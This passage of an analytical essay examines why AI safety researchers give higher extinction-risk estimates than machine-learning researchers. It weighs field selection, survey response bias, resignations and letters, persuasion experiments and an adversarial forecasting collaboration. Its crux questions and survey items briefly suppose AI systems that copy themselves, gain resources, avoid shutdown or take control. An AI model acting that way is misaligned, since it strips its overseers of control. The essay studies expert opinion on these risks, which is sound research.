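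A researcher with no opinion could also repeat a figure from the news, and the answer would look well considered. AI language models may do something similar. Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 of them, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating patterns from their training data, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

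Grace replies that we can't avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate AI relies on some estimate of the danger, even if it is unstated, and she would rather it rely on the guesses of many well-informed people than on one official's. She agrees that readers should treat the results as rough estimates, but thinks they are accurate enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction.

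Rough numbers can still be useful for comparing groups. Hospital patients who rate their pain from 0 to 10 are making up a number, but if patients on one ward average 8 and those on another average 3, patients on the first ward are probably in more pain. The comparison goes wrong only if the wards use the scale differently. Safety researchers and machine-learning authors may well do so, because safety researchers have discussed their probabilities with each other for years, while most machine-learning authors rarely have to give one. That could distort the size of the gap, but it would be surprising if people who answer 25% were no more worried on average than people who answer 10%.

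## Who enters each field and who answers the surveys

Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one between safety leaders and machine-learning authors, even if it weren't very strong. People select themselves when they choose a field, decide whether to stay in it, and decide whether to answer a survey. There is little direct evidence about why people enter either field. Resignations and open letters show that some capabilities researchers are worried, but not how many. The evidence about who answers ESPAI is better. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate its risk estimates, but concern about catastrophe could be rare among machine-learning authors only if that bias were very strong.

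### Choosing a field

If researchers knew the same facts but weighed them differently, the more worried ones would be more likely to go into alignment research.

| Risk estimate | Researchers | Chance of entering alignment | Enter alignment | Do other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 1% | 5 | 495 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 15 | 285 |
| 40% | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | 60 | 940 |

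The median estimate is 40% among the 60 who enter alignment and 2% among the other 940, though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The means are closer together:

$$\frac{5 \times 2\% + 15 \times 10\% + 40 \times 40\%}{60} \approx 29\% \qquad \frac{495 \times 2\% + 285 \times 10\% + 160 \times 40\%}{940} \approx 11\%$$

That 18-point difference is close to the 16 points between the means for summit attendees and machine-learning authors.

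A large gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that alignment researchers know something others don't. But the entry rates are invented, so the example doesn't prove that the real gap arose this way or show who is right.

Learning could have produced the same 60 answers. Suppose 60 people entered alignment at random, and 30 of them put the risk at 2%, 18 at 10% and 12 at 40%. If 25 of those at 2% and three of those at 10% then read the literature and raised their estimates to 40%, the field would again have five people at 2%, 15 at 10% and 40 at 40%. A survey taken afterwards couldn't show which of the two had happened.

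Even with selection this strong, 160 of the 200 people who put the risk at 40% stay out of alignment. We should therefore expect to find worried people in capabilities research whether or not selection explains the gap.

The real figures don't require selection nearly this strong. At least half of the summit attendees put the risk at 25% or more, compared with 26% of machine-learning authors. Suppose the attendees came from a population with the same spread of opinion as those authors, and never changed their minds. People who put the risk at 25% or more would then have to be

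$$\frac{0.50 / 0.50}{0.26 / 0.74} \approx 2.8$$

times as likely as everyone else to end up at the summit. The same calculation for estimates of 70% or more, which 15% of attendees and about 5% of machine-learning authors gave, produces a factor of 3.4. Both numbers are rough because the two surveys asked different questions at different times.

A factor of about three is surprisingly small. If worry mainly decided who joined, we might expect a bigger gap. Perhaps salaries, friends and available jobs matter more, or many worried people think they can do more good by building AI carefully themselves.

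No published survey appears to have asked a large sample from either field why they joined or what they believed beforehand. Better evidence exists about a much smaller decision, attending a public event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the risk estimates that an audience at Harvard gave before the event began. Their mean was 50.5%, compared with 34% among safety leaders at the summit and 16.2% among the machine-learning authors who answered a similar question in 2023. Most people in a public audience presumably haven't spent years studying AI safety, so specialist knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

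However, the Harvard question was asked more than two years after ESPAI's and offered ranges instead of a blank space for a number. It also included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to imagine AI development without any safeguards. People in the audience could also have become worried by reading about AI at home before they decided to attend.

A better test would use applicants to alignment fellowships. An organiser could ask all applicants for a risk estimate when they apply and again a year later, then compare those who got in with those who narrowly missed a place. If selection explains the gap, both groups should start with high estimates and stay close together. If studying alignment makes people more worried, the fellows' estimates should rise more.

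### Resignations and open letters

Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He continued to do pretraining research there until a week before he resigned, when he switched to research on making models safer. The switch didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom", and he announced his resignation on 8 September.

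Coxon was worried before he became a safety researcher, so his week in the new job can't have caused his worry. A survey of Anthropic in mid-August would have counted him as a capabilities researcher, but one in the first days of September would have counted him as a safety researcher. Each move like his lowers the average risk estimate among the remaining capabilities researchers, even if nobody changes their mind. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

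Worried employees have a financial reason to stay, or at least to delay leaving. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when employees' shares start to vest. He left with no Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. If most worried employees wait for their shares to vest, resignations will come months or years after the worry begins.

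Coxon also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals. He was afraid that competition would later lead companies to do things like skip steps in overseeing their models. His resignation is therefore evidence that he expected a bad outcome, not that he had discovered wrongdoing his colleagues didn't know about. Surveys are also meant to measure such expectations.

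Departures like his would take a long time to change the balance of opinion in capabilities research. Suppose a fifth of a company's capabilities researchers are very worried and 20% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of their colleagues. If the company hires nobody, the worried share after five years is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8^5}{0.2 \times 0.8^5 + 0.8 \times 0.9^5} \approx 12\%$$

So even if worried staff left at twice the normal rate for five years, their share of the workforce would fall by less than half. In a fast-growing company, the opinions of new recruits would probably matter more than these departures.

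Many worried people don't leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but kept his job. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he puts the risk over the next decade above 10%. The Free Press Journal adds that this estimate assumes no stronger regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave 70% on the same assumption. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, also supported the warning.

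But Hubinger, Williams and Christiano all work on safety. Their support confirms that some safety researchers are very worried, which nobody disputed, but it is little evidence of what the people who worked beside Coxon in pretraining think. Sarma et al. note that close colleagues often disagree about risk, so we can't assume those people agreed with him just because they saw the same models.

In a thread that Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes, Coxon wrote of his colleagues that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, capabilities researchers are more worried than they appear in press interviews, and an anonymous survey should find higher estimates of risk. But people may also talk more gloomily to a colleague they know is afraid.

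A count of public resignations can't show how common worry about AI risk is among capabilities researchers. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 capabilities researchers. At the first, 100 are very worried, and one in 50 of those resigns publicly. At the second, 1,000 are very worried, but good pay and loyalty keep nearly all of them there, and only one in 500 resigns publicly. Each company has two public resignations, though worry is ten times as common at the second. Researchers who think the risk is tiny have nothing to announce, so the news will always feature more worried researchers than unworried ones.

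The Pacing the Frontier letter, with more than 1,100 signatures from employees of AI companies, is stronger evidence than any single resignation. Worry about the pace of development extends beyond a few unhappy people and beyond safety teams, since the signatories include several chief scientists. But the letter has the same problem as the resignations, because we don't know how many people could have signed it. The 533 signatures from Anthropic would be more than half the staff of a company with 1,000 employees, but only about a tenth of one with 5,000. To learn about capabilities researchers, we would also have to separate their signatures from those of safety researchers, lawyers and salespeople.

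People also sign or refuse for reasons other than their risk estimates. An engineer might sign because respected colleagues had signed, while another who puts the risk at 30% might refuse because he fears his manager's reaction. People who read the letter and disagreed had no way to record that on it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in signatures could mean that its staff are more worried, that more of its staff heard about the letter, or that signing felt safer there.

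A company could find out how common worry is among its pretraining researchers by anonymously surveying a random sample of 200. If most of them replied, the results would be more informative than resignations.

### Who answers ESPAI

Critics of ESPAI suspect that researchers who aren't worried about AI ignored the survey. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this with a vague invitation, a payment of about $50 and repeated reminders. In a 2023 trial, they offered money to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another random 5%. They report that the paid group had a substantially higher response rate, and they then chose to pay everyone.

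The 2023 figures show where the team lost people.

| Stage in 2023 | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 |
| E-mail addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

Very few people could have left because they disliked the questions, since about 82% of those with working addresses never opened the survey. Only 492 people opened it without answering anything. According to AI Impacts, they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Another 128 people started answering but didn't finish.

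We can calculate the most that these 620 people could have changed the result. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question put the risk at 10% or more. If all 620 would have given a lower figure, the share among everyone who opened the survey would be about

$$\frac{0.47 \times 2{,}650}{3{,}270} \approx 38\%$$

That would be a noticeable drop, but only if every single person who left was relatively unworried, which is very unlikely.

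The 2022 results are less reliable, because only 73% of respondents finished the survey. The share of machine-learning authors giving at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but some of this apparent fall may have come from a change in who reached the question. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered it. The others can't all have put the chance below 10%, but if they had, the 2022 share among all respondents would have been about 36%, and there would have been no fall.

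The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the 2023 survey are a greater source of uncertainty. The invitation named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, so someone who recognised AI Impacts might have guessed what it would ask about. In 2022 the team tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. AI Impacts admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, but if MIRI's logo had attracted many worried people or driven away many unworried ones, the rates would probably have differed more.

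AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part. A few people even wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But there can't have been many safety researchers among the respondents, because only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Suppose we remove that entire 10.3%, and assume that all of them put the risk at 10% or more. The share of the remaining respondents who did so is

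$$\frac{47\% - 10.3\%}{100\% - 10.3\%} \approx 41\%$$

Safety researchers therefore can't account for most of the concern that ESPAI found. The sample could still be biased, because researchers who haven't studied AI safety may be mildly worried and so slightly more willing to answer.

Some people refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, for example, objected to the survey's assumptions. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people used it. Two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, which included helping people who campaign to slow AI down and drawing attention away from present problems. These replies show that such refusals happen, but 12 people out of many thousands are too few to show how common they are.

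In 2023 the team also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these differences have little effect on the risk estimates. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave higher risk estimates than others, so the shortage of answers from Asia probably made the survey's results slightly too low. The comparison relies on public records of characteristics such as age, country and citations, so it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond.

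We can still work out how much such a bias would matter. In the December 2024 round, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose people with estimates that high were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, and call their true share of the population *p*. Then

$$\frac{2p}{2p + (1 - p)} = 0.51 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.51}{1.49} \approx 34\%$$

For example, a team might survey 1,000 researchers, of whom 342 put the risk at 10% or more. If 20% of those 342 and 10% of the other 658 reply, the team receives about 68 answers from the more worried group and 66 from the rest, so 51% of the answers come from the more worried group. Other assumptions give the following results.

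| How likely those giving at least 10% were to answer, compared with others | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

Even if the more worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer, a quarter of machine-learning authors would put the risk at 10% or more, so a sizable minority of the field would still take the danger seriously.

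The medians are more sensitive to response bias than these shares. If the true share were 34%, the median in December 2024 would be below 10%, and probably back at the 5% of earlier rounds. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be slightly under half and the true median would be below 5%. AI Impacts thinks a bias strong enough to create the 5% median is implausible, mainly because respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median. This is good evidence against the claim that activists filled the survey, but weaker evidence against the possibility that mild worry made ordinary researchers slightly more willing to reply.

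The response rate fell from about 15% in 2023 to about 10% in 2024, which also makes changes over time harder to interpret. Over the same period, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extinction rose from about 47% to 51%, counting all three versions of the question together. If worried researchers became about a fifth more likely to respond relative to everyone else, that alone would explain the rise. AI Impacts suggests measuring the bias by paying some people much more than $50. If the larger payment brought in many more answers and the average estimate fell, we would know that the usual sample was more worried than researchers overall.

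### The missing frontier staff

If the industry researchers who answered are similar to those who didn't, the team could easily correct the shortage of industry answers by giving each one more weight until industry had its proper share. This probably wouldn't change the overall estimate much, because the median in 2023 was at least 5% in both industry and academia.

Weighting can't make up for the absence of frontier researchers who were never on the list because their employers keep the work secret. Other industry staff, such as people who build systems to detect credit-card fraud, are a poor substitute for them.

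Suppose the frontier companies employ 2,000 capabilities researchers, 200 of them are on ESPAI's list, and 20 of those respond. The survey has more than 2,000 respondents, so the median for machine-learning authors would hardly move whether all 20 put the risk at zero or at 90%. ESPAI could therefore represent its own population well and still be very weak evidence of how capabilities researchers at frontier companies compare with alignment researchers.

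### The summit's guest list and reading

The summit organisers chose whom to invite, so their survey has a different problem from ESPAI's. The commenter who objected that most guests came from one cluster of ideas also said that the organisers gave guests memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled the guests, and then presented the answers as the views of leaders in AI safety. He called this an echo chamber. His main example was takeover by people using AI. Several widely read memos described it as a priority, and 73% of respondents then wanted more work on it.

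In reply, the organisers' side gave reasons to doubt that the reading had much influence. The organisers had highlighted certain memos at the start, but soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its users got many votes, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer. The organisers' side also said that many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but conceded that the organisers lacked complete data on this.

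The votes are reasonable evidence that attendees already cared about the subject, but people also tend to vote for whatever their friends are discussing. The organisers could mostly settle this by comparing answers submitted before and after the memos appeared.

The memos are more likely to have affected the answers about priorities than the risk estimates. Someone who read an essay arguing that dictators might use AI could easily decide to move money towards that problem. Their risk estimate would change only if they came to believe that such a dictatorship was more likely than they had thought, or that it counted as permanent human disempowerment. Even then, a few days' reading seems unlikely to explain much of a 16-point gap.

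The guest list matters more, but we can't tell in which direction it moved the result. If the invited cluster represents 30% of thinking about AI safety, as the commenter guessed, and the other 70% had the same mean as machine-learning authors, about 18%, the mean for the whole field would be

$$0.30 \times 34\% + 0.70 \times 18\% \approx 23\%$$

But the people outside the cluster also include some who want to stop AI development altogether. If the other 70% had a mean of 60%, the mean for the whole field would be 52%. Inviting a wider range of people could therefore have raised or lowered the estimate.

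Another commenter was more concerned with who counted as a leader than with which camps were present. He thought any gathering that large would include people with very different amounts of influence, and that averaging their answers would be a poor way to learn what the field's leading thinkers believe. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the few people in each camp who most strongly reject the consensus, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well on that test.

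The published results also leave out people who answered but didn't agree to share their answers, and we don't know how many there were. Someone with an unusually high or low estimate might have refused for fear that colleagues would recognise it, even without a name attached.

If worried people were more likely to answer the surveys, the effect on the comparison depends on whether this bias was equally strong in each. Suppose people who put the risk at 25% or more were twice as likely as others to answer ESPAI, and the summit survey had no such bias. The true shares giving at least 25% would then be 50% at the summit and 15% among machine-learning authors, so the real gap would be wider than the published one. If the summit survey had the same bias, the true share there would be 33%, still more than twice the 15% among machine-learning authors.

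## Whether learning the arguments changes researchers' minds

If alignment researchers worry more because they know more, other people should become more worried as they learn the arguments. In the studies so far, most people who encountered the arguments changed their estimates little or not at all. Sceptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject in 2023 raised their median estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%. This is good evidence that people can study the arguments thoroughly and remain sceptical, but it is weaker evidence about capabilities researchers, because none of these studies examined them separately.

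### Familiarity and worry

Field asked his respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. He found that 63% (70% among academics) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but in his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People can accept an idea without knowing what specialists call it. About 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the main conclusion of instrumental convergence. Only 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, so at least 14% accepted the conclusion without really knowing the term. Gaps in vocabulary are also common among experts. For example, 41% of respondents knew at most the name of Markov random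 fields, a fairly specialised tool in machine learning, and safety researchers were less familiar with such concepts than other respondents.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that people overstate catastrophic risks. Respondents who knew the term therefore tended to take the risks more seriously, but this accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of it may come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were worried. They made up 9% of respondents, and their average answer to the statement was about 1.7 points below everyone else's. Suppose they were also two points more familiar with the term, on a scale from 0 to 4, and that familiarity made no difference to opinion within either group. If answers typically varied by 1.3 points for familiarity and 1.2 for opinion, the correlation across the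 whole sample would be

$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.91 \times 2 \times (-1.7)}{1.3 \times 1.2} \approx -0.18$$

The familiarity figures in this example are guesses, but a handful of specialists could produce most of the correlation even if reading about AI safety had never changed any academic's mind.

The same explanation works less well for Field's question about switching AI off. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. The safety researchers' mean answer was 1.29 out of 5, so low that none of the seven or so can have agreed. If all of them knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, about half the figure for people who didn't know it. But fewer than 20 people would remain in the familiar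 group, so chance could account for much of the difference.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that knowledge causes worry. Someone who becomes worried about AI has more reason than an unworried colleague to look up the literature. People who enjoy speculating about future technology might also be more likely both to read about AI safety and to find its arguments convincing.

The 2023 ESPAI gives the knowledge explanation less support. Respondents who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "very little" thought ("I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (the subject had come up in conversation a few times) had a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject were at most somewhat more worried. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low estimates, the people who had barely thought about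 the subject should have given lower estimates than the rest.

But the same median can hide real changes of mind. Imagine 100 researchers who all start at 5% because it seems a reasonable guess. They study the arguments, and 20 of them move to 30%, 20 move to 0.5%, and the other 60 stay where they are. The median is still 5%, but the mean has risen to

$$\frac{20 \times 30\% + 20 \times 0.5\% + 60 \times 5\%}{100} \approx 9\%$$

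If the 20 people at 30% then go into alignment research, the knowledge and selection explanations are both partly right. A researcher could also spend years thinking about intelligent machines without reading any alignment research.

### A passage, an interview and a talk

Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave each respondent one of four passages, which took less than five minutes to read, and asked how much they agreed with the same nine statements before and after. In one, the well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell summarised the fears about alignment. Another, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about the dangers of new technologies in general. The fourth, included for comparison, was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

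Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The alarming passages had about the same effect as the news article. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews and may become defensive when someone challenges them. The result fits poorly with his suggestion that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity, since people who only lacked information should have responded when they were given some.

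The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, however. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes typically varied by 0.7 points, the margin of error on the difference between two passages would be

$$1.96 \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{22}} \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

Academics and safety researchers were 1.7 points apart on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Reading a passage could therefore have closed nearly a quarter of that gap without Field being able to detect it.

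Some readers clearly understood the passage and rejected it. One objected that extrapolating the past shrinking of transistors far enough gives transistors smaller than the laws of physics allow. That is a reasonable objection to predictions based only on past trends, and a second passage of the same kind would probably not resolve it.

Discussing the arguments for an hour may change researchers' minds more than reading a page of text. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented some of the arguments for worrying about advanced AI. Gates had picked 92 of them at random from people who submitted papers to two leading conferences. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

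That result is striking for one conversation, but it doesn't measure how worried people became. A lasting effect could be anything from a new research interest to a firmer objection, and some people may have overstated the effect out of politeness. Researchers who agree to an hour-long interview may also be more open to the subject than those who decline. Gates remarks in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that people established in their careers have more settled ideas about the world, so changing their minds takes much more dialogue than changing younger people's.

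The 2026 study of a Harvard audience measured risk estimates directly, before and after an event that lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, then responded to questions from the audience and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher. Soares and Kestin cowrote the study. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

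| How familiar people were with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A little** | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| **Moderately** | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| **A great deal** | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| **Expert level, by their own account** | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This result only partly fits the knowledge explanation. The arguments moved people who hadn't met them before, as the explanation predicts, but people who already knew the subject well should also have arrived more worried than the newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant correlation between familiarity and the estimates people gave beforehand. After the event, people less familiar with the subject gave higher estimates than those more familiar with it. Perhaps newcomers overreact to a persuasive speaker,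 then lower their estimates as they learn the objections. Or the newcomers who chose to spend an evening on this subject may have been unusually worried already.

The survey probably gives a rough idea of the direction of the change but a poor idea of its size. People chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%. They had also just spent an hour hearing about extinction and may have felt some pressure to sound concerned. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

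The audience started from such high estimates that we can't simply add 12 points to a machine-learning author's estimate. A better comparison uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving from 50% to 62% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. For an author who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same multiplication gives

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{62}{38} \approx 0.18 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{0.18}{1.18} \approx 15\%$$

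So even if machine-learning authors responded as strongly as these newcomers, and the effect lasted, the typical author's estimate would still be well below the safety leaders' median of 25%.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough test was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried participants a median of 31.

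The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Before the project began, the sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive for humanity, along with other material chosen by people who take the risk seriously. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The discussion continued in an online forum.

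Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential only if humanity went extinct or if, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. An AI that took control but left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Worried group, before | Worried group, after |
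|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| **Mean** | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| **Highest estimate** | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| **Lowest estimate** | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing mistake. In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. If the sceptics' estimates had been low because they didn't know the arguments, most of the change should have come from them.

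News seems to have influenced the worried group at least as much as the sceptics' arguments did. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to discuss AI regulation. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were responding better than they had expected. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover by AI, which is not clearly a better outcome.

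Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for each side's best arguments, and the two groups produced similar lists. The worried participants knew that sceptics thought extinction required many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be difficult, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why competition might make companies careless. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its force. But these sceptics knew the case for danger far better than most of Field's respondents did, and their median estimate was still less than a hundredth of the worried group's.

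Some of the two groups' other forecasts were closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being, compared with 40% in the worried group. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that robots would lag behind software, and that people would have time to respond to the first signs of danger.

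Both groups had discussed the facts at length but judged them differently. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Similarly, Yoshua Bengio understood the argument in 2019 but changed his mind only after using ChatGPT.

### Events that would bring the groups together

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, which the project defined as questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The organisers turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030 or soon after. They asked each person how likely the event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened, then calculated how much closer each pair of opponents should expect their estimates to be once they knew the answer.

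The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Take a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael from the worried group, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would rise to 30.5%, so they would be about 30.3 points apart. If METR didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and they would be 19.2 points apart. Blake and Yael together gave the finding about a 22% chance, so their expected disagreement afterwards is

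$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6 \text{ points}$$

That is only about one point less than the initial gap of 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a slightly different measure, based on logarithms, and put the reduction at about 5%. Most of the reduction would come from METR finding nothing, which would reassure the worried group.

Their results for some of the other questions were:

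| Event | Disagreement removed for a typical pair |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 5.4% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2.0% |
| The computing power needed for top performance falls a hundredfold within a month | 1.4% |
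| Four published studies show AI systems pursuing instrumental sub-goals | 0% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in one year before 2070 | −5.3% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | −10.3% |

A negative number means the pair should expect to disagree more once they know the answer. For example, participants disagreed about how to interpret very fast economic growth, which could show either that people can control powerful AI or that AI has become powerful enough to be dangerous.

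Published demonstrations of instrumental sub-goals wouldn't change the median estimate in either group. This is some evidence against the view that familiarity with instrumental convergence would settle the argument. But the result partly reflects the question, since some participants thought such studies would be easy to produce and would prove little.

The last result in the table suggests that the groups also disagree about whom to trust. The worried group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if three of the five alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, so each group gave more weight to people who already thought as it did.

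The small percentages don't mean that nothing could change the sceptics' minds. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. Sceptics also couldn't consistently expect to become much more worried. A person who gave a 10% chance to ending up at 1% would already need an estimate of at least

$$0.10 \times 1\% = 0.1\%$$

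to allow for it. The organisers also didn't ask what people would think if several of the events happened together, which might move them much further than any one event.

### Whether 80 hours is enough

Defenders of the knowledge explanation can reply that none of these people became experts. The writer Scott Alexander made this point about the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, in which neither specialists nor superforecasters persuaded the other group. He thought even a clever person couldn't absorb the subject in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 project partly to answer such critics, giving participants one subject, better teachers and far more time.

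Eighty hours is only two working weeks. An alignment researcher who has worked full-time for three years has spent about 5,000 hours on the subject, more than sixty times as long. Some of what they know, such as how often promising safety methods fail when tested, may be hard to pass on in an essay or a video call. The project also recruited sceptics who had put the risk below 1% in the previous year's tournament even after hearing some of the arguments, so it excluded anyone those arguments had already persuaded. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who may rely more on historical comparisons than capabilities researchers do.

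So the project can't rule out that years of study make people more worried. But it makes it hard to maintain that sceptics have just missed a few key arguments and would change their minds if somebody explained them properly. If knowledge changes minds mainly through long experience, better introductions to AI safety will not do much to close the gap.

The effect of years of study would also be hard to separate from selection, since few researchers who find the arguments weak after 80 hours will spend another 5,000 hours on them.

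## Whose forecasts have proved more accurate

Neither worried nor unworried forecasters have a clearly better record, and no one appears to have published a comparison of alignment and capabilities researchers' accuracy on the same questions. In the largest relevant tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of catastrophic risk. AI experts have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, while some prominent forecasters from the safety field have overestimated it.

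### Forecasts that come due

Anyone can check a forecast of next December's best score on a mathematics test when December arrives. Risk estimates usually cover the whole century or have no deadline, so almost none have come due. Even survival until 2100 would settle little. A person who put the risk at 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and a person who put it at 10% gave it a 90% chance, so survival would favour the first person by a factor of only

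$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1$$

Forecasting records can therefore test risk estimates only indirectly, by showing whether people who predict AI progress well report higher or lower risks. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

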